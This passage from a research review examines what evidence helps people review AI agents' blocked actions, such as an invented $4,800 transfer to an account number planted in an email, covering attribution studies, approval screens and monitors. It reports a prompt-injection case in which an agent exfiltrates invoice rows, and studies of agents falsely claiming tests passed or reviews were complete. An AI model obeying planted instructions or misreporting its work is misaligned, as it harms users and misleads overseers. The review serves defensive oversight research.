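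*Agent-Sentry* (2026) discusses almost the same payment. A user asks an agent to pay a bill from a file, and the agent finds an account number it has never used. The guard records the source of each argument and checks the number against a list of known accounts. If the number isn't listed, a language model judges whether it came from ordinary content or from a passage that gives commands. A fake invoice that looks just like a real one can still pass. How common this problem is depends on how people write requests. *Agent-Sentry* argues that real users would often give at least one sensitive detail themselves, whereas benchmark prompts tend to leave everything to the file.

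The identity of the source also matters. Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Standing, Not Truth*, study agents that choose products from a catalogue. Because the user's request does not name a product, the catalogue influences every choice more than the request does, so influence can't separate good choices from bad ones. They propose checking whether a source is entitled to make claims about a given subject. For example, a supplier is entitled to state its own bank details, but a stranger using the supplier's name is not. The reviewer therefore needs to know who sent the email, though even the real supplier could give the wrong details by mistake.

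To decide on the $4,800 transfer, a reviewer needs the exact wording of the user's instruction to check whether it allowed the agent to take an account number from an email. Some review interfaces display provenance, which shows whether the agent took the number from there. The reviewer also needs a record of the supplier's account that does not depend on the email. A finding that the email had a large influence can still help the reviewer choose which text to read first. If the instruction allowed the lookup and the number matches the independent record, that influence is no reason to keep the payment blocked.

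## Do reviewers decide better when they see attributions?

Even a faithful attribution belongs on a review screen only if people decide better with it than without it. In one well-known experiment, five anaesthetists used records of past operations to judge whether a patient's blood oxygen would fall too low. They did better with a model's prediction and its SHAP values than on their own. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* that the experiment had no condition with the prediction alone, so the whole improvement may have come from the prediction. A reviewer of the $4,800 transfer would see the payment and the score of 0.91 in any case, so a test should measure how much adding the bars improves the reviewer's decisions.

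### Students and simplified alerts

*A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing* (Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy, 2019) asked 159 people, mostly students, to separate a classifier's correct alerts from its false ones. It is one of the clearest experiments on this question, though also the furthest from real review.

In the first part, 102 undergraduates judged ten alerts from a model that picked out people earning more than $50,000 a year. They saw five facts about each person and the model's confidence score. They judged the alerts twice, first without SHAP values and then with them, and their accuracy was 59% without and 61% with, a difference that could easily be chance. A further test ruled out a true difference of more than five percentage points, which is stronger evidence than a failure to find an effect. But there were only ten alerts, and people who have just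 given an answer may be reluctant to change it.

The second part avoided that problem by showing each case only once. The 57 participants, mostly graduate students, judged alerts about pupils' mathematics grades. They saw 13 facts about each pupil and, for half of the cases, SHAP values as well. SHAP again made no significant difference to accuracy or to participants' reported effort.

SHAP values changed which facts people considered. For one pupil, 2 of 20 written answers mentioned absences when no SHAP values were shown, compared with 11 of 29 when absences had a long SHAP bar. Weerts and colleagues saw shifts like this in five of 14 cases. The attributions drew attention to facts that people would otherwise have ignored, but this did not lead to better answers.

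After the first part, the students discussed their decisions in groups and wrote 22 reports. They relied mainly on the facts about the person, then on the model's confidence score. They mostly used SHAP to decide how far to trust that score. They took a sensible-looking explanation as a sign that the alert was correct, and discounted the score if the explanation looked odd. This is a natural way to use an explanation, but it bases trust on how plausible the explanation looks rather than on how accurately it reflects the way the model produced the score.

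### Eight kinds of attribution compared with none

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues also tested their eight Shapley formulations on 37 people, who together reviewed 3,735 cases from the study's five datasets. Only five of the participants were professional fraud analysts, though many of the others knew machine learning and Shapley values well.

The screen showed the model's risk score, the raw data, a bar chart of the four largest attributions, and short sentences generated from the bars, such as a statement that a person's age was high. The explanations differed from case to case only in the formulation used to calculate the attributions, and some cases came with no explanation. Participants decided whether each case was a risk, then rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong and the explanation as clear or confusing.

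The table gives the results as odds ratios, where 1 means no effect. For example, an odds ratio of 1.5 for confidence would raise the chance of a "strong" rating from 40% to 50%. The ratios for accuracy and confidence compare each explanation with showing no explanation, while those for clarity compare it with the average explanation.

| Formulation | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
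| Fixed, zero | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 |
| Fixed, mean | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 |
| Uniform | 0.84 | 1.02 | 0.79 |
| Marginal | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 |
| Joint-marginal | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 |
| Conditional | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 |
| Counterfactual | 1.02 | 1.55 | 1.25 |
| Filtered conditional | 0.79 | 1.30 | 0.68 |

No formulation reliably improved accuracy, though the estimates are not very precise. The best estimate, 1.19 for joint-marginal values, has an uncertainty range of about 0.8 to 1.7, so these values could still provide a useful gain. But three formulations had estimates well below 1 and four had estimates close to it, which would be unexpected if attributions generally helped.

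Confidence rose much more clearly than accuracy. Three formulations had odds ratios near 1.5 for confidence but barely changed accuracy. This is worse for a reviewer than no effect, because people who feel sure are less likely to look up the supplier's record or ask a colleague.

The model's error was by far the strongest predictor of a wrong decision. The further the score was from the truth, the more often participants were wrong. They may have followed the score, or the same cases may have been hard for both them and the model. Either way, an attribution is worth showing only if it helps people notice these errors, and there is no sign in the accuracy figures that any of the eight did.

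The offline measures predicted people's reactions poorly. Participants found fixed-zero values the most confusing, although these had the best deletion score. They also found filtered conditional values confusing, although these had the best insertion score and were the most concentrated. Across individual cases, none of the offline measures was associated with greater clarity or confidence, and people were less confident when an explanation gave most of the credit to a few features.

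This is a problem for studies that stop at offline measures. *Evaluating Explainable AI for Deep Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection System Alert Classification* (Kalakoti, Vaarandi and colleagues, 2025) scored SHAP, LIME and two other explanation methods on real network alerts from a university in Estonia. One test checked whether the explanations highlighted five features that the university's security analysts considered important. The match was close, and the researchers took it as validation. But agreement with experts' expectations measures plausibility, and no analyst in the study used the explanations to make a decision.

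Most of the researchers on the eight-formulation study work at Feedzai, which sells fraud-detection software. The company has little to gain from a finding that a standard feature of such software doesn't improve decisions, so bias in that direction seems unlikely. But Feedzai researchers also took part in the two studies described next, and two of them, Sérgio Jesus and Pedro Bizarro, worked on all three, so the three results are less independent than they look.

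### The same fraud analysts, tested twice

*How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) tested conditions much closer to real review. Three professional analysts who check payments for an online retailer judged real transactions that were hard for the retailer's model to classify. They judged 200 from the data alone, then 200 with the model's risk score as well, and finally 300 with each of three explainers: SHAP, LIME, and TreeInterpreter, a method for models made of decision trees. Each explanation listed six features, in red if they raised the risk and in green if they lowered it.

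Half of the transactions were fraudulent, so guessing would have been 50% accurate. The analysts were 62% accurate with the data alone. Seeing the model's score made them about 15 seconds faster per case but cut their accuracy to 51%. Adding an explanation raised accuracy to between 57% and 60%, still below the result without the model. The unsafe approval rate was already 64% with the data alone and rose to 75% with the score.

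Amarasinghe and colleagues later described the gain from explanations as statistically significant, but Jesus and colleagues themselves report that it was not. The baseline for that gain, in which analysts saw only the score, may also be unreliable. On the few transactions that all three analysts judged this way, they agreed with one another no more than chance would predict. Explanations may have looked helpful partly because the analysts did unusually badly with the score alone.

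Amarasinghe and colleagues then ran a new experiment with the same analysts, retailer and model, on transactions the analysts had not seen before. They made several changes to bring it closer to the analysts' real work:

- The share of fraud was 15%, as in the real review queue, instead of 50%.
- Analysts could pass a doubtful transaction to a senior colleague, as they can at work.
- There were 500 transactions in each condition.
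- Two extra conditions used fake explanations. One listed random features, and the other listed irrelevant ones, such as the last two digits of an IP address.
- The main measure was money lost through wrong decisions, not accuracy.

With the values the researchers chose, the share of revenue lost was:

revenue lost = (0.8 × value of legitimate sales declined + 3 × value of frauds approved) ÷ (4 × value of all legitimate sales)

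A legitimate sale counts for four times its value because a satisfied customer brings in future business worth three times the purchase. Declining it costs 0.8 times its value, since many customers pay another way and few leave for good. Approving a fraudulent sale costs three times its value in refunds, lost goods, fees and the further fraud it attracts. A wrong approval is therefore 3.75 times as bad as a wrong refusal of the same size.

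| What the analysts saw | Accuracy, 2021 | Frauds caught, 2021 | Accuracy, 2024 | Frauds caught, 2024 | Revenue lost, 2024 | Seconds per case, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62% | 36% | 77% | 49% | 9.5% | 79 |
| Data and score | 51% | 25% | 82% | 49% | 8.9% | 51 |
| SHAP added | 60% | 31% | 82% | 38% | 9.7% | 67 |
| TreeInterpreter added | 57% | 26% | 81% | 41% | 10.0% | 66 |
| LIME added | 59% | 27% | 83% | 39% | 11.6% | 58 |
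| Random features added | – | – | 83% | 39% | 9.0% | 56 |
| Irrelevant features added | – | – | 81% | 30% | 9.7% | 62 |

None of the three explainers significantly changed revenue lost, accuracy or the share of cases passed to a senior colleague, compared with the score alone. SHAP slowed the analysts by about 16 seconds per case and TreeInterpreter by about 14. The real explanations led to no better decisions than the fake ones.

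The analysts could tell real explanations from fake ones. They said they were sure of their decision over 10 percentage points more often with a real explanation than with the score alone, and they rated the information on the screen as much poorer when the explanation was fake. Practice may explain some of the rise in confidence, because they saw the conditions in a fixed order. It can't explain all of it, because the fake explanations came last and confidence fell again.

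### Why the two fraud studies disagreed

The choice of measure explains part of the difference. If 15% of transactions are fraudulent, an analyst who approves everything is right 85% of the time, which is more accurate than any result in the table. In the second experiment, the score raised accuracy by almost six points, mainly because analysts approved more transactions (81% instead of 72%). They caught no more fraud, and the amount of revenue lost barely changed. The score's main benefit was speed, and accuracy alone overstates how much it improved the analysts' decisions.

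The apparent gain in 2021 is more likely due to the poor result with the score alone, in a sample of 200, than to the unrealistic share of fraud. If half of the transactions in the second experiment had been fraudulent, and the analysts had caught the same share of frauds and declined the same share of legitimate sales, their accuracy would have been about 69% with the score alone and 64% to 65% with explanations. A sample with 50% fraud would therefore have made explanations look worse.

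The second experiment is the better guide, but it doesn't prove that attributions are harmless. The analysts caught 49% of the frauds with the score alone and about 40% with an explanation. Each condition contained only about 75 frauds, so the drop could be chance, but it could also be a real increase in unsafe approvals. The study doesn't show how other people would react, because it had only three analysts, although they were all the analysts available for this work.

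In interviews afterwards, the analysts asked to see how the highlighted features had corresponded to past decisions. They also wanted the screen to use the highlights to bring up the data they needed to check. Both changes would help analysts use the attributions to find evidence, rather than treat them as a verdict on the case.

### What security analysts said and did

Security operations centres are teams that watch an organisation's computer systems for attacks. Their analysts decide whether an automated alarm is real, which is much the same job as reviewing a blocked payment.

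Eriksson and Grov (2022), in *Towards XAI in the SOC*, interviewed ten people who work in or support a security operations centre (SOC). Each saw one alert from a hand-written rule and one from a neural network. The neural network's alert came with SHAP or LIME values for its three most important features. The interviewees valued the new leads, and one said the methods pointed to features they would never have thought of checking. But they found the explanations insufficient for making a decision. They also wanted to know what kind of attack had triggered the alert, where in the network the data came from, how earlier alerts of the same type had turned out, and how often the model had been right before.

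The interviews measure opinions, and the fraud studies show that opinions can differ widely from performance. A feature that no analyst would have checked might be a real discovery or a quirk of the training data, and analysts' enthusiasm for it doesn't show which. Their complaints are more informative because they are about specific things that an attribution leaves out. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of the field, reports similar obstacles. Explanations often don't match the concepts that security staff work with, and they aren't part of the tools that staff use to investigate.

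*Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026) tested analysts' performance but not the effect of attributions. Twelve full-time analysts at a European security operations centre judged six cases built from real alarms in their own systems and explained each decision in writing. Their decisions were correct 83% of the time, but only 39% of their explanations identified the actual cause. Neither expertise nor self-confidence predicted who would explain correctly.

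People can therefore decide well without knowing why an alarm went off. This weakens the case for attributions, since that is mostly what they explain. But someone who decides correctly for the wrong reason may make a mistake the next time.

In one of the six cases, the alarm came from a scheduled scan by one of the organisation's own security servers. An analyst who looked up the machine in the list of company equipment could dismiss the alarm at once. A SHAP chart might have accurately shown that the number of connections weighed heavily in a model's output, but the analyst needed to know that the machine belonged to the company, which the chart would not have shown.

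In *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), researchers worked inside a security operations centre before building anything for it. They saw analysts repeatedly collect evidence from several systems, then use local knowledge to decide. The existing tools did little to reduce this collection work. The researchers designed an AI assistant to gather the evidence and draft a report, and left the decision to the analyst.

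### Facts about the score and facts about the case

The simplest explanation for these results is that an attribution adds little to what the reviewer already sees. In every SHAP experiment, participants could see the underlying data, as a reviewer of the $4,800 transfer would. Bars of 0.455 and 0.405 show that the guard reacted to a new recipient and an unusual amount, but the reviewer can see both facts in the payment itself. The only new information is how strongly the guard reacted, which doesn't help the reviewer determine who owns the account.

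*How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?* (2026) examines systems that flag employees who may be stealing data or causing damage. It distinguishes three levels of support for an explanation of an alert. An explanation could reach all three and still not show that the feature it highlights represents malicious intent.

An attribution could still help by discrediting a flag, which is how the students in Weerts and colleagues' study tried to use it. But a strange attribution has at least three possible causes: the guard may be wrong, the guard may have detected something that people overlook, or the attribution may be unfaithful. The bars look the same in each case, so the reviewer has to investigate the payment to find out which cause applies, and by then the bars hardly matter.

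### When explanations do reduce overreliance

Explanations have helped people in other experiments. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people decide, not necessarily consciously, whether checking an AI's answer is worth the effort. On this account, an explanation reduces overreliance (accepting the AI's answer when it is wrong) only if it makes checking much easier.

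That would explain many earlier failures. In one experiment, participants answered questions about a text, and reading the AI's explanation took about as much effort as reading the text. In another, participants estimated the calories in a meal from a photograph, and checking the AI's figure for each ingredient was about as hard as estimating the whole meal themselves. Participants had little reason to check the AI's answer, so they often accepted it.

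Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the idea in five experiments with 731 people recruited online. Participants had to find which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. In some conditions it also gave the route to that exit as an explanation. Whenever the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall.

A route highlighted on the maze made no clear difference to overreliance on small and medium mazes, which people could solve fairly easily, but reduced it on the largest, a 50-by-50 grid. The same route written as a list of directions ("left, up, right") did not help at any size, because following the list was about as tedious as solving the maze. In a small follow-up, the highlight turned blue from the point where the route crossed a wall, and the 15 people who saw this version never accepted a wrong answer. Participants also relied less on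 the AI when a correct answer earned them 50 cents rather than one cent.

These experiments show that overreliance isn't inevitable, and they suggest why Shapley values do so little to reduce it. Anyone can check a highlighted route against the maze, and a wrong answer always leaves a visible fault. With a Shapley attribution, the bars for the new recipient and the unusual amount look the same whether the guard is right or wrong about the transfer. The bars may help a reviewer find the relevant fields faster, but they don't make it any easier to find out whether the account belongs to the supplier.

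The maze is a very favourable test of explanations, since the researchers' explanations always exposed the error by design and the screen showed everything needed to spot it. Reviewers in real settings rarely have either advantage. Someone reviewing a payment, for example, has to look up the supplier's record or the user's instruction unless the software has already fetched them.

Vasconcelos and colleagues also describe earlier research that took a different approach and forced people to think, for example by making them wait before seeing the AI's explanation. This reduced overreliance, but it also made people reject more of the AI's correct answers. Participants did best in the conditions they liked and trusted least. This finding and the rise in confidence in the fraud studies are good reasons not to choose a review screen by asking reviewers which they prefer.

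### From tables of features to agent actions

None of these experiments involved an AI agent. The fraud studies are the closest, and how far they apply depends on the action under review. The $4,800 transfer is a tool call with a few named fields, much like a row in a table, so attributions probably wouldn't help there either. A long shell script or a chain of emails takes real effort to read, and Oliveira e Silva and colleagues caution that their results may not hold for language. A highlight that led straight to the dangerous line could save as much work as being shown the route through a large maze. But the highlight would have to be right, and the earlier evidence on shaded words gives little reason to assume it would be.

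The reviewers may also differ. Fraud analysts judge payments all day and know what fraud looks like, but the person who approves an agent's action is often the user who gave the instruction, or a colleague with other work to do. That person may know less about fraud but more about what the agent was supposed to do. The experiments don't show whether an attribution is more likely to help a newcomer learn where to look, as it did for some of the students, or to give them confidence that an expert would not have.

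The two cases also differ in how much worse a wrong approval is than a wrong refusal. The share of harmful cases in the retailer's review queue was, by coincidence, close to the 15% in the invented example. But a wrong approval cost the retailer only 3.75 times as much as a wrong refusal, so approving an average transaction was the right choice even without further evidence. In the invented example, a wrong approval is 20 times as bad as a wrong refusal, so to approve an action the reviewer needs evidence that is at least 3.6 times as likely to appear when the action is harmless as when it is harmful.

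An analyst's approval in the second fraud experiment was evidence of this kind. Analysts were about 1.7 times as likely to approve a legitimate transaction as a fraudulent one when they saw the score alone, and about 1.5 times as likely when they saw any of the three explanations. Analysts who faced higher costs would presumably approve less readily, which would make each approval stronger evidence. But the ratio would still have to more than double to justify releasing the $4,800, and adding attributions did not raise it.

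## Which evidence helps reviewers reject unsafe actions and approve safe ones?

Facts about the action seem to help reviewers more than attributions do. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 80 people reviewed actions proposed by AI agents on one of four screens. People who saw a bare prompt were 1.7 times as likely to approve a harmless action as a harmful one, much like the fraud analysts who saw only a score. With the most helpful screen, the ratio was 3.55, just below the 3.6 that the reviewer of the $4,800 transfer needs.

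### A permitted action with a forbidden result

In one scenario, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only the summary totals to the auditor. The agent follows instructions planted in a vendor's note and copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. It then asks for permission to send the file to the auditor. The tool is permitted, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name is unremarkable. A reviewer can recognise the problem only by knowing that the file contains raw invoice rows and that the user wanted only the totals sent.

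Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation. A local violation, such as a payment to a forbidden recipient, is visible in the proposed action. The $4,800 transfer resembles a cumulative violation, because the agent is allowed to pay this supplier and nothing in the tool call shows that the account number came from an email.

The participants were unpaid volunteers recruited through social media, 20 for each screen. Each made 12 decisions, half of them about harmful actions, for a total of 960.

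| Screen | What it showed | Harmful actions approved | Harmless actions approved | Comprehension | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare prompt | A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57% | 16 s |
| Exact action | The file, recipient and other arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 68% | 23 s |
| Full log | The user's instruction and every earlier step as well, in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 77% | 39 s |
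| Ledger | The same facts as the full log, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 82% | 33 s |

Unsafe approvals were 30.8 percentage points lower with the ledger than with the bare prompt. The exact arguments account for 11.7 of those points, the instruction and log for 10.8, and the reorganisation for 8.3. General caution could explain part of the drop, since participants also approved fewer harmless actions, but those approvals fell by only about 6 points.

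The benefit of reorganising the facts is uncertain. After adjustment for differences between people and scenarios, participants with the ledger approved 7.9 points fewer harmful actions than those with the full log, but the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. Adding facts produced a 22.5-point drop, nearly twice that margin of error, so chance is a much less likely explanation. Ledger users also decided about five seconds faster than log users, but both groups found the work considerably more demanding than people with the bare prompt did.

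Applying these approval rates to the 59 flags in the invented example, where a wrong approval counts as a loss of 20 units and a wrong block as a loss of one, gives a total loss of about 103 with the bare prompt, 83 with the exact action, 65 with the full log and 51 with the ledger. Blocking everything would give a loss of 50. The comparison is a little unfair to the participants, who had no reason to treat a wrong approval as 20 times as bad and would presumably have approved fewer actions if they had. Still, comparing the account number with the supplier's record reduced the loss to 19 in the same example, because it provided a fact that separates harmful payments from harmless ones, and a good layout can't replace that fact.

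Another study also found a high rate of unsafe approvals, as this experiment did with the bare prompt. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants whose agent asked them for permission at each action approved 96 of the 238 actions (40.3%) that went beyond what the agent should have done.

Seeing an action's exact arguments helps reviewers only if they can tell what the action would do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and 31 involved approval prompts that showed a command without its effect on the files. For example, approving a routine-looking request to run "python3 setup.py" allows whatever code the script contains. Similarly, a reviewer can't tell who owns an account from its number alone.

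### How the ledger connects the facts

The ledger follows four design principles:

- It quotes the user's restriction word for word, so the reviewer does not have to rely on memory.
- It shows the exact tool, file and recipient from a record that the agent did not write. If any of these change after the review, the software checks the action again.
- It states the combined effect of the action and the relevant history in one place.
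- It links that statement to the recorded events behind it and marks missing evidence as missing.

In the invoice example, the reviewer reads that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the approved auditor. The screen doesn't label this a violation. The researchers left out a verdict because the full log didn't contain one and they wanted to compare only the presentation. Their experiment therefore doesn't show whether a verdict would help reviewers or make them less careful.

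To produce such a statement, software has to know what each file came from. A program that the researchers call a monitor records the agent's tool calls and keeps an ancestry for every file:

ancestry of a new file ⊇ all the ancestries of the inputs the agent read to make it

The symbol ⊇ means "includes at least". The rule errs on the side of caution, because it counts every input the agent read as an ancestor, even though the agent may not have copied anything from it. This probably creates clutter, since a payment drafted after the agent read 50 emails would have 50 ancestors.

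The ledger did not help with violations that depended on several steps. Participants approved 7 of 30 such actions with the ledger and 7 of 30 with the full log. The groups are too small to be conclusive, but a single statement may compress a long sequence of steps too much for a reviewer to follow.

### A separate answer for missing evidence

The monitor judges each action as allowed, a violation, or unknown, and it returns "unknown" when its record of the action's history is incomplete. Hossain and colleagues tested it on 120 violating actions and 120 matched harmless ones, without human reviewers.

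| Monitor's verdict | Violating actions | Harmless actions |
|---|---|---|
| Violation | 107 | 5 |
| Unknown | 6 | 2 |
| Allowed | 7 | 113 |

An "allowed" verdict was 16 times as likely for a harmless action as for a violating one, so it was much stronger evidence that an action was harmless than an approval from any of the four groups of participants. "Unknown" was three times as likely for a violating action as for a harmless one, though this is based on only eight cases. Software that displayed "unknown" as "no violation found" would present weak evidence of harm as a sign of safety.

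These results depended on giving the monitor the user's specific restriction, and general warnings about sensitive actions were a poor substitute. Without the restriction, the monitor caught 30 of 80 cumulative violations instead of 69, and its false alarms rose from 5 to 15 out of 120.

The monitor also needs a complete record. When the researchers removed part of it, the monitor caught only 51 of the 80 cumulative violations, and blocking every "unknown" case reduced the share of harmless tasks that agents completed to 77%. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending the unknown cases to a person and specifying what evidence is missing, which seems a sensible use of a reviewer's time.

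The participants saw only correct consequence statements. A mistaken statement could mislead a reviewer just as an unfaithful attribution can, and Hossain and colleagues call for a study of whether reviewers would notice the mistake. A statement about a file's origin is at least easier to check than a Shapley value, because the reviewer can open the event it refers to.

### Marking the words that meet a rule

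When the evidence is a long text, the reviewer also has to find the part that matters. *Explainability and Hate Speech* (Calabrese, Neves and colleagues, 2024) tested two ways of helping 25 professional moderators at Snapchat. Each moderator decided whether 2,400 posts broke the platform's policy. They saw 800 posts alone, 800 with the text of the rule the post had supposedly broken, and 800 with coloured tags on the relevant phrases, such as those naming the group under attack or comparing it to animals.

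Moderators spent about 18 seconds on a post. The tags saved 1.34 seconds, or 7.4%, while the rule alone made no difference (0.02 seconds). Neither changed accuracy significantly. With the tags, nine moderators became faster, three became slower, and 13 showed no clear change. All three who slowed down had started with the tagged posts, so they may have been getting used to unfamiliar material.

Showing moderators the rule may not have helped because they already knew their policy well, and most said they read the quoted rule only when in doubt. The user's instruction, which was part of what helped in the approval study, differs from case to case, and a colleague who opens a blocked payment may never have seen it.

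Unlike an attribution, these tags show which words meet which part of a rule, whether or not any model relied on those words. A moderator can therefore check a tag by reading the phrase. In the email about the transfer, a similar tag could mark "our new bank details" as a change of account, which the company's rules might require someone to confirm by phone.

The tags were mostly correct by design. Human annotators produced them because the best model available at the time had an F1 score of only 53% on the task. The researchers then added errors, so that 80% of posts had a correct explanation, 10% broke the policy but had a wrong explanation, and 10% did not break the policy at all. Accuracy held up even on the posts with wrong explanations, but experienced moderators may be harder to mislead than other reviewers. Nine in ten posts broke the policy, whereas most flags in the invented example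 are false alarms, so tags that help a person confirm a violation quickly may not help them recognise a false alarm.

### Reading the record of an agent's work

People miss things in full logs, which can contain dozens of steps. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser and displays its steps with summaries and screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm.

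In the first study, participants used the agent's ordinary display. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium, and ten of 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. The most common cause, which occurred six times, was that the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of those participants noticed. In another task, the log recorded that three items had been added to a shopping cart when only two had, and the participant believed the log.

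The second study compared three summaries of finished tasks: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with links to screenshots, and a checklist of the task's requirements with a list of the agent's assumptions. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants judged it correctly 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the checklist. The tasks differed between the summaries, so these figures are only a rough guide. The participants' explanations are more informative. Those who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process had looked reasonable, but a reasonable process can still include a wrong price or a thief's account number.

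In the third study, researchers compared the ordinary interface with one that linked a checklist and a list of assumptions to the full log. Accuracy was 77.1% with the new interface and 72.9% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. Participants took an average of 230 seconds to correctly reject a wrong answer with the new interface and 271 seconds without it. But when they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 on a seven-point scale with the new interface and 3.6 without it. With 12 participants, all these estimates are uncertain, and the interval for the rise in confidence only just excludes zero. The rise does match what happened to the fraud analysts who saw attributions.

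One possible reason is that the researchers filled in the checklist by hand from the agent's own account. If the log wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the interface showed a green tick, which could make the agent's mistake more convincing. Hossain and colleagues' ledger uses an independent record and has no ticks, and its users' confidence matched their accuracy slightly better than it did for people with the full log. Nobody has tested whether this difference in design explains the different results.

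Participants liked seeing the agent's assumptions and what it had failed to find, and some used the assumptions to spot errors. A list of completed steps leaves both out. For the transfer, the most important assumption is that the account in the email belongs to the supplier. The most important omission may be that the agent never opened the supplier file.

### What agents report about their own work

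An agent might attach a note to the transfer, such as "Supplier details verified, payment ready", and reviewers would naturally use it to save time. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), an interview study, developers described watching agents work live and reviewing the work afterwards, and an agent's own report is often the first thing they see. Three studies from 2026 compare such reports with the record of what the agents did.

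*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) analysed 5,851 real sessions with coding agents. A typical session had 59 actions and a final report with four claims. On average, the report mentioned 9.4% of the actions. Any short report has to leave out most of the work. It is more worrying that when an agent had departed from its stated plan, its report tended to resemble the plan more than the actions. One agent reported that all tests had passed when it had searched the test files but never run them.

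The study also tried using a language model to check whether the log supported each claim. On a sample of 99 claims, the model accepted 67%, while a person who read the same logs accepted 36%, so the study drew no conclusions from the model's verdicts. Before adding an automatic check of agents' claims to its review screen, a company would need to run the same comparison with a human reader.

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined 435 reports from the same collection of sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. It also classified 339 such claims from cases where a user had objected and the agent had admitted the problem, and 69% of these overstated the agent's success, often when the agent had done some real work. For example, one agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests and reported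 "Done", but it had sent the result to the wrong copy of the project, so the user's request was unfinished.

Their automatic checker did much better than the one that failed. It compares each claim with the agent's recorded actions, using a list of common kinds of misreporting. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. Without the list, the same model found only 60%.

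*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) tested 12 recent models on five tasks that required reviewing every file in a folder. In 68% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file completely unread. In 53% of those incomplete runs, it explicitly claimed a full review, and in another 27% it did not mention the gap. Runs with a false claim of completeness missed 58% of the planted defects, compared with 32% for runs that opened every file. The researchers designed the tasks to be long and tedious, so agents probably overclaim less often in ordinary work.

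These agents often got claims like "Supplier details verified" wrong, although none of them was asking permission to pay someone, and a note about a single payment is easier to get right than a report on a long programming session. The review software can search the log for the supplier lookup and show the record it returned. If the log contains no such lookup, the screen should show that beside the agent's note.

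### Two proposed evidence packets

*BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) describes a packet of evidence for people who label difficult cases in a safety benchmark. It contains the relevant policy rule, the disputed part of the conversation, the tool calls and their outputs, and the state of the system before and after, with the differences marked. It also includes the result of an automatic check, the verdicts of two AI judges with their confidence, and the reason they disagree. To confirm that an agent shared a file, the software checks the tool call and the change in the system rather than accepting the agent's statement.

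This packet is for judging actions that have already happened. A blocked transfer has no resulting state to record, so the software would have to predict one, as in the ledger's consequence statement. The judges' verdicts might also influence a reviewer who has not yet looked at the facts.

*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) proposes a bundle of information for reviewers who must approve changes to a computer network in advance. It contains the exact difference between the old and new settings, the conditions that must hold before the change, the results of completed checks, and links to the evidence. It also includes a plan for trying the change on a small part of the network and instructions for undoing it. A similar bundle for a bank transfer might show that the transfer cannot be undone, which the reviewer should know before approving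 it.

Both lists share items with the ledger, particularly the rule, the exact action and links to the evidence. But neither packet has been shown to improve approvals. Bilal and colleagues caution that their bundle "does not imply that approval quality is automatic".

### The $4,800 transfer on a better screen

With these findings, the company can replace the shaded email and the attribution bars with something more useful. The details below are invented.

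| Part of the screen | What the reviewer sees | Where the software gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | "Pay the supplier", and the company's rule that payments go to the account on file | The user's message and the company's policy |
| Exact action | Transfer $4,800 to the account ending in 4417 | The tool call that is waiting for approval |
| Origin of the account number | An email that arrived on Monday from an address the company has not seen before | The log of the agent's steps |
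| Independent record | Account ending in 9082, used for the last 11 payments | The supplier file |
| Consequence | $4,800 would go to an account that appears only in Monday's email, and the company could not reverse the transfer | The four rows above and the bank's terms |
| Not found | Any confirmation from the supplier that its account has changed | A search of the company's records |

A reviewer could reject this transfer quickly, mainly because the two account numbers differ. If they matched and the company still owed the money, the same screen would support approval. Each row would link to the message, log entry or record behind it. The agent's note could appear further down, labelled as the agent's own version of events.

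If the software can't open the supplier file, the row for the independent record should read "Supplier file unavailable", and the payment should stay blocked until someone finds another way to check the number. Leaving the row out would hide the missing check and make the payment look safer.

A matching account number can also mislead. Suppose the agent copied the number from the email into a spreadsheet, used the spreadsheet to update the supplier file, and then paid the account in the file. The transfer would match the file only because the agent had changed it. To catch this, the reviewer needs to see when the account number in the file last changed, who or what changed it, and each step from the email to the transfer. The ledger did no better than the full log on chains of this kind. Hossain and colleagues suggest a compact diagram or a step-by-step derivation instead, but they have not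 yet tested either.

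## Do reviewers still read the evidence when flags come often?

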